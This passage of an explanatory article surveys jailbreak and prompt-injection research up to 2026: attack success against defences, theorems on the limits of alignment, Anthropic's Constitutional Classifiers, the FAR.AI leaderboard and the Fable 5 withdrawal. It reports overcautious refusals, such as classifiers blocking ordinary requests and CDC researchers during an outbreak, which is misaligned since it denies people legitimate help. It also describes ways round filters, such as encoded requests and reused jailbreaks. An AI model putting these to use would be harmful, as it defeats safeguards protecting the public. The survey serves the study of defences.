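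On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a static test set would have made the model look immune. The search attack's success rates on GPT-5 Mini were well below 90%, which suggests that the underlying model matters at least as much as the defence around it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed.

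Human attackers together did even better, succeeding in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, compared with 69% for the search. The comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

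The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner than the headline suggests, because ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. The other two are RPO, which adds an optimised protective instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. None of the twelve is a leading laboratory's full set of safeguards. Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, is only one possible component of such a set, and the team tested it against prompt injection. The team does report that its attacks still worked when it combined several guardrails.

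The results also weaken Carlini's 2024 complaint that nobody knows how to test these defences. A skilled team with enough computing power can evidently show that a bad defence fails. Confirming that a good one works is harder, because a failed automated search proves little when people can still break the defence. The automated tools are improving, though. *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can now design attack algorithms that outperform the more than thirty earlier ones they started from.

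### What repeated attempts add up to

Most individual attempts in the contest failed. In one scenario, where Prompt Sandwiching defended GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. An attacker can usually try again, so even a rate this low can leave a system at risk.

Take a defence that stops 99% of attempts, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 gets through is

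$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%. The attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. To keep the chance of any failure in 500 attempts below 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.998% of them.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a defence always fails on 1% of harmful topics and never on the others. It still stops 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker who cares about only one topic has a 1% chance of success however often they try. A similar effect may explain why Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

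Learning has the opposite effect, because it gives later attempts better odds than early ones. The trained attacking model did badly at first but improved dramatically within a few rounds. People who share successful methods have the same advantage. The 99.3% figure therefore illustrates how small leaks accumulate, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular system.

Account bans mainly increase the number of accounts an attacker needs, and do less to reduce the chance of eventual success. If a company closes an account after five blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker a 4.9% chance. Making 500 attempts then takes 100 accounts, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is still 99.3%. On average, an attacker would need about 20 accounts to succeed once. That is a minor nuisance if accounts are free, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity.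 Bans also work only on attempts that the company notices, and an attacker who can practise on a similar open model uses up fewer accounts.

### Whether any theorem rules out a solution

Several theorems show that jailbreaks are impossible to eliminate from systems that satisfy particular assumptions, but none shows this for real chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether real chatbots satisfy those assumptions.

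The best-known result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Now let the prompt consist of sentences typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$. Each of them is more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$, so conditioning on it shifts weight towards $\mathbb{P}_-$. If the average difference in log-probability is at least $\beta$ per sentence, the odds in favour of the bad component grow by a factor of roughly $e^\beta$ with each one. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

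$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's guaranteed level of misbehaviour.

Because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, safety training that reduces $\alpha$ adds little protection. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5, the bad component has a weight of about 15 in a billion, yet a five-sentence prompt is enough for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Training that made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller would lengthen that prompt by less than a sentence and a half. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one also lengthens the required prompt only logarithmically.

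The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The bad component must have a weight above zero, remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes, and misbehave after every possible prompt. Containing such a component is a much stronger condition than giving almost any string some tiny probability, which language models do. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a real model, so they fine-tuned models to stand in for them and left for future work the question of whether real models decompose this way. A limit on prompt length could also protect a model in theory. The theorem concerns only the model itself, so it does not cover a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the answer.

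*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make but slow to open, and extra processors don't help because each step depends on the one before. If a prompt hides a harmful request in a puzzle, a model with enough time can open it, but the faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

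This requires that time-lock puzzles exist, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model. It also requires a model that will solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues construct such a model, but concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that no fast prompt filter can protect certain models, but not that any commercial chatbot is among them. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than this result. The gap between filter and model does exist in practice. The same article describes an experiment in which encoded requests got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the models could decode them and the filters could not.

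An output filter can check the model's answer without solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about outputs applies to answers whose harm is hard to detect, and they give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. It is not obvious that the theorem covers plainly written weapon instructions.

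Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that training which only makes harmful outputs less probable can never bring their probability to zero. This is true almost by definition, but the probability can still be too small for any attacker to exploit. In their experiments, the rate of harmful output fell as they gave filters more queries, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

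## Layered safeguards and the dispute over what counts as solved, 2025 and 2026

The makers of the best-protected chatbots still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but they no longer expect it to refuse all of them. They add other checks, on the assumption that any single check will sometimes fail. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, describes the usual layers. Safeguard classifiers check the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer, and probes detect warning signs in its internal activity. Companies also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and ban some of them.

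Extra layers help most when they miss different attacks, and Gleave warns that several checks based on the same internal activity may all fail together. Gleave also thinks account bans are weak for now, because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. Anthropic has blocked accounts based in China, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. Gleave would rather require a minimum deposit, so that each new account costs money but needs no identity check.

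The goal has changed along with the method, and Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a would-be weapon maker without training needs a universal jailbreak, because such a person can't tell good instructions from bad and needs reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and attackers can retry, but it shows why a company might accept some harmful answers that a researcher working on adversarial images would have counted as failures.

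### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content that covers certain subjects rather than defining harm in general. For instance, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. Anthropic makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. After each token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and generates new examples.

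Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it over two months, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range. Attackers had to find one method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

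However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, and refusing that much makes attacks much easier to withstand. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but the test set was static, and results on static test sets had misled researchers before.

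Human attackers got further than the automated attempts had. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. The rules helped the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to see whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use a company would respond to the attacks it noticed.

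Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a new version in January 2026. An answer can look harmless until one sees it next to the prompt, so the new classifier examines both together. This raised costs by half, and the researchers brought them down again by screening all traffic with a cheap linear probe. At token $t$ the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

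where $\psi_t$ is a list of the guarded model's own internal activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores (before $\sigma$ is applied):

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

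The combination works better than either part alone because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

The table compares the old design with three stages of the new one. A serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
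|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer examined together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a small classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses less computing than the old one. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that comparison uses the 0.38% refusal rate reported in 2025. Compared with the old design's rate when retested, the drop is about a third.

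The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious breaks on average, so seeing only one is weak evidence that the final version is stronger. The questions and prizes also changed during the programme. Still, in 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a method that got it to answer all eight questions.

How much weight that result deserves depends on who the attackers were. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with the small screening classifier either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

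Jailbreaking may make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack on the old design and to 32% under another. Florian Tramèr's group had earlier measured accuracy losses of up to 92% from jailbreaking and called this the "jailbreak tax". More recent work at Anthropic found that the tax has almost disappeared in newer models, and Gleave advises against relying on it.

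### The AI Security Leaderboard

Companies had mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, which made them hard to compare. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500.

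Timm and colleagues used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To avoid running every attack on every request, they first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and then on 24 more. Attacks that succeeded on half the requests in each round were then tested on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list.

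| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. In a check against human labels, the judges erred on the strict side, missing 24% of the successful attacks and counting 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The cost figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking than for estimating actual prices.

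The two zeros are harder to interpret. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. By the sceptics' standard, this was only a static test. The sample was also small, even for fixed attacks. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Since the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, several hundred thousand working ones could have gone undetected. FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard and warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that passing does not certify a model as secure.

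Other tests from the same summer support the ranking more than they support the zeros. F5 (2026), a security company, also put Fable 5 at the top of its list and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. In Cisco's tests of 15 somewhat older models, attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Single-message attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3% against GPT-5.4, but attacks over longer conversations succeeded 11% and 25% of the time, respectively. These rates are for attacks in general, and a model can be vulnerable to some attacks without having a universal jailbreak. According to the notes to Gleave's interview,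 a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards.

Chatbots whose weights anyone can download are in a much worse position. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested one of the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for FAR.AI in May and reported the results in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plainly worded harmful request. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The quickest attack took fifteen minutes and reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

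All three attacks went through DeepSeek's own online service, so they didn't depend on open weights. But open weights do make the problem permanent. DeepSeek can update its service, but it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave out any classifiers the company might add.

### Gleave's change of mind

Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent most of that time convinced that nobody would solve it. In the 2026 interview, Gleave was more optimistic about one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns, and said "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

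The main reason is that a jailbreak has to achieve more than an attack on an image classifier, which only has to flip one label. A jailbroken model has to understand the harmful aim and pursue it coherently for thousands of tokens without triggering any of the monitors around it. Gleave finds that it is very hard to stop even a jailbroken model from mentioning its harmful plans in its written reasoning. If allowed only one layer of defence, Gleave would make the model reason before answering and would monitor the transcript. One of Cisco's results fits this preference. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded less often with reasoning turned on, by 45 percentage points, though Cisco did not establish why.

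The leaderboard also offers some support. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks well in biology, though they were weak in other domains. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, whereas its predecessor had ten. Companies have worked on biology longest, and Gleave thinks the line between acceptable and dangerous requests is also clearer there than in chemistry. This suggests that much of the weakness in other domains comes from lack of effort, and that developers could fix it with methods they already know.

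Gleave makes two large exceptions. The first is open-weight models. FAR.AI tests every leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to break it. The second is dual use, where the same answer serves good and bad purposes. Monitors are little help when nothing in the conversation looks harmful. In biology, a company can refuse broadly, though the results can be absurd. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. The results can also be serious. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. In cybersecurity, broad refusal hardly works, because malicious code resembles ordinary system software and AI companies earn much of their money from coding.

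Many of the sceptics' arguments still apply despite this change of mind. Gleave's argument covers only help whose purpose the model and its monitors can recognise, so it does not cover harmful projects split into innocent-looking questions. An advantage for defenders also does not mean that no jailbreak exists. Gleave claims that finding and using one will take more resources than most attackers have, which does not address Carlini's doubts about testing.

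### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 the dispute led Anthropic to briefly withdraw two of the world's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards to date. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

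The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government considered this a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed nothing special. When Anthropic repeated the test, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

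Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, for an unpaid outside opinion. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Moussouris described the supposed jailbreak as a request for help finding and fixing bugs, which is everyday defensive work, and called the result "the model working as intended". Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

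One apparent solution was to make the models impossible to jailbreak. Axios mentioned this option in a report that Willison quotes, but added that perfect resistance might be impossible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had also said that it was "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust. On 15 June, Willison noted reports that Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees due to meet the Commerce Department that day.

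In the end the government accepted less and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the model resists new techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, according to Anthropic, government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

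Everyone involved knew what the model had produced, but they disagreed about whether it was harmful and had no agreed definition to settle the matter. Anthropic had made the question harder by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone could therefore get past the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous, which is how Anthropic described the Amazon case.

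After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories, from prohibited to benign. The list classifies finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and otherwise as high-risk, in which case Fable 5 should refuse. A classifier therefore can't decide from the text alone, because the right answer depends on what competing products can do.

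The company also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores zero overall. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would apparently score zero.

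Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.
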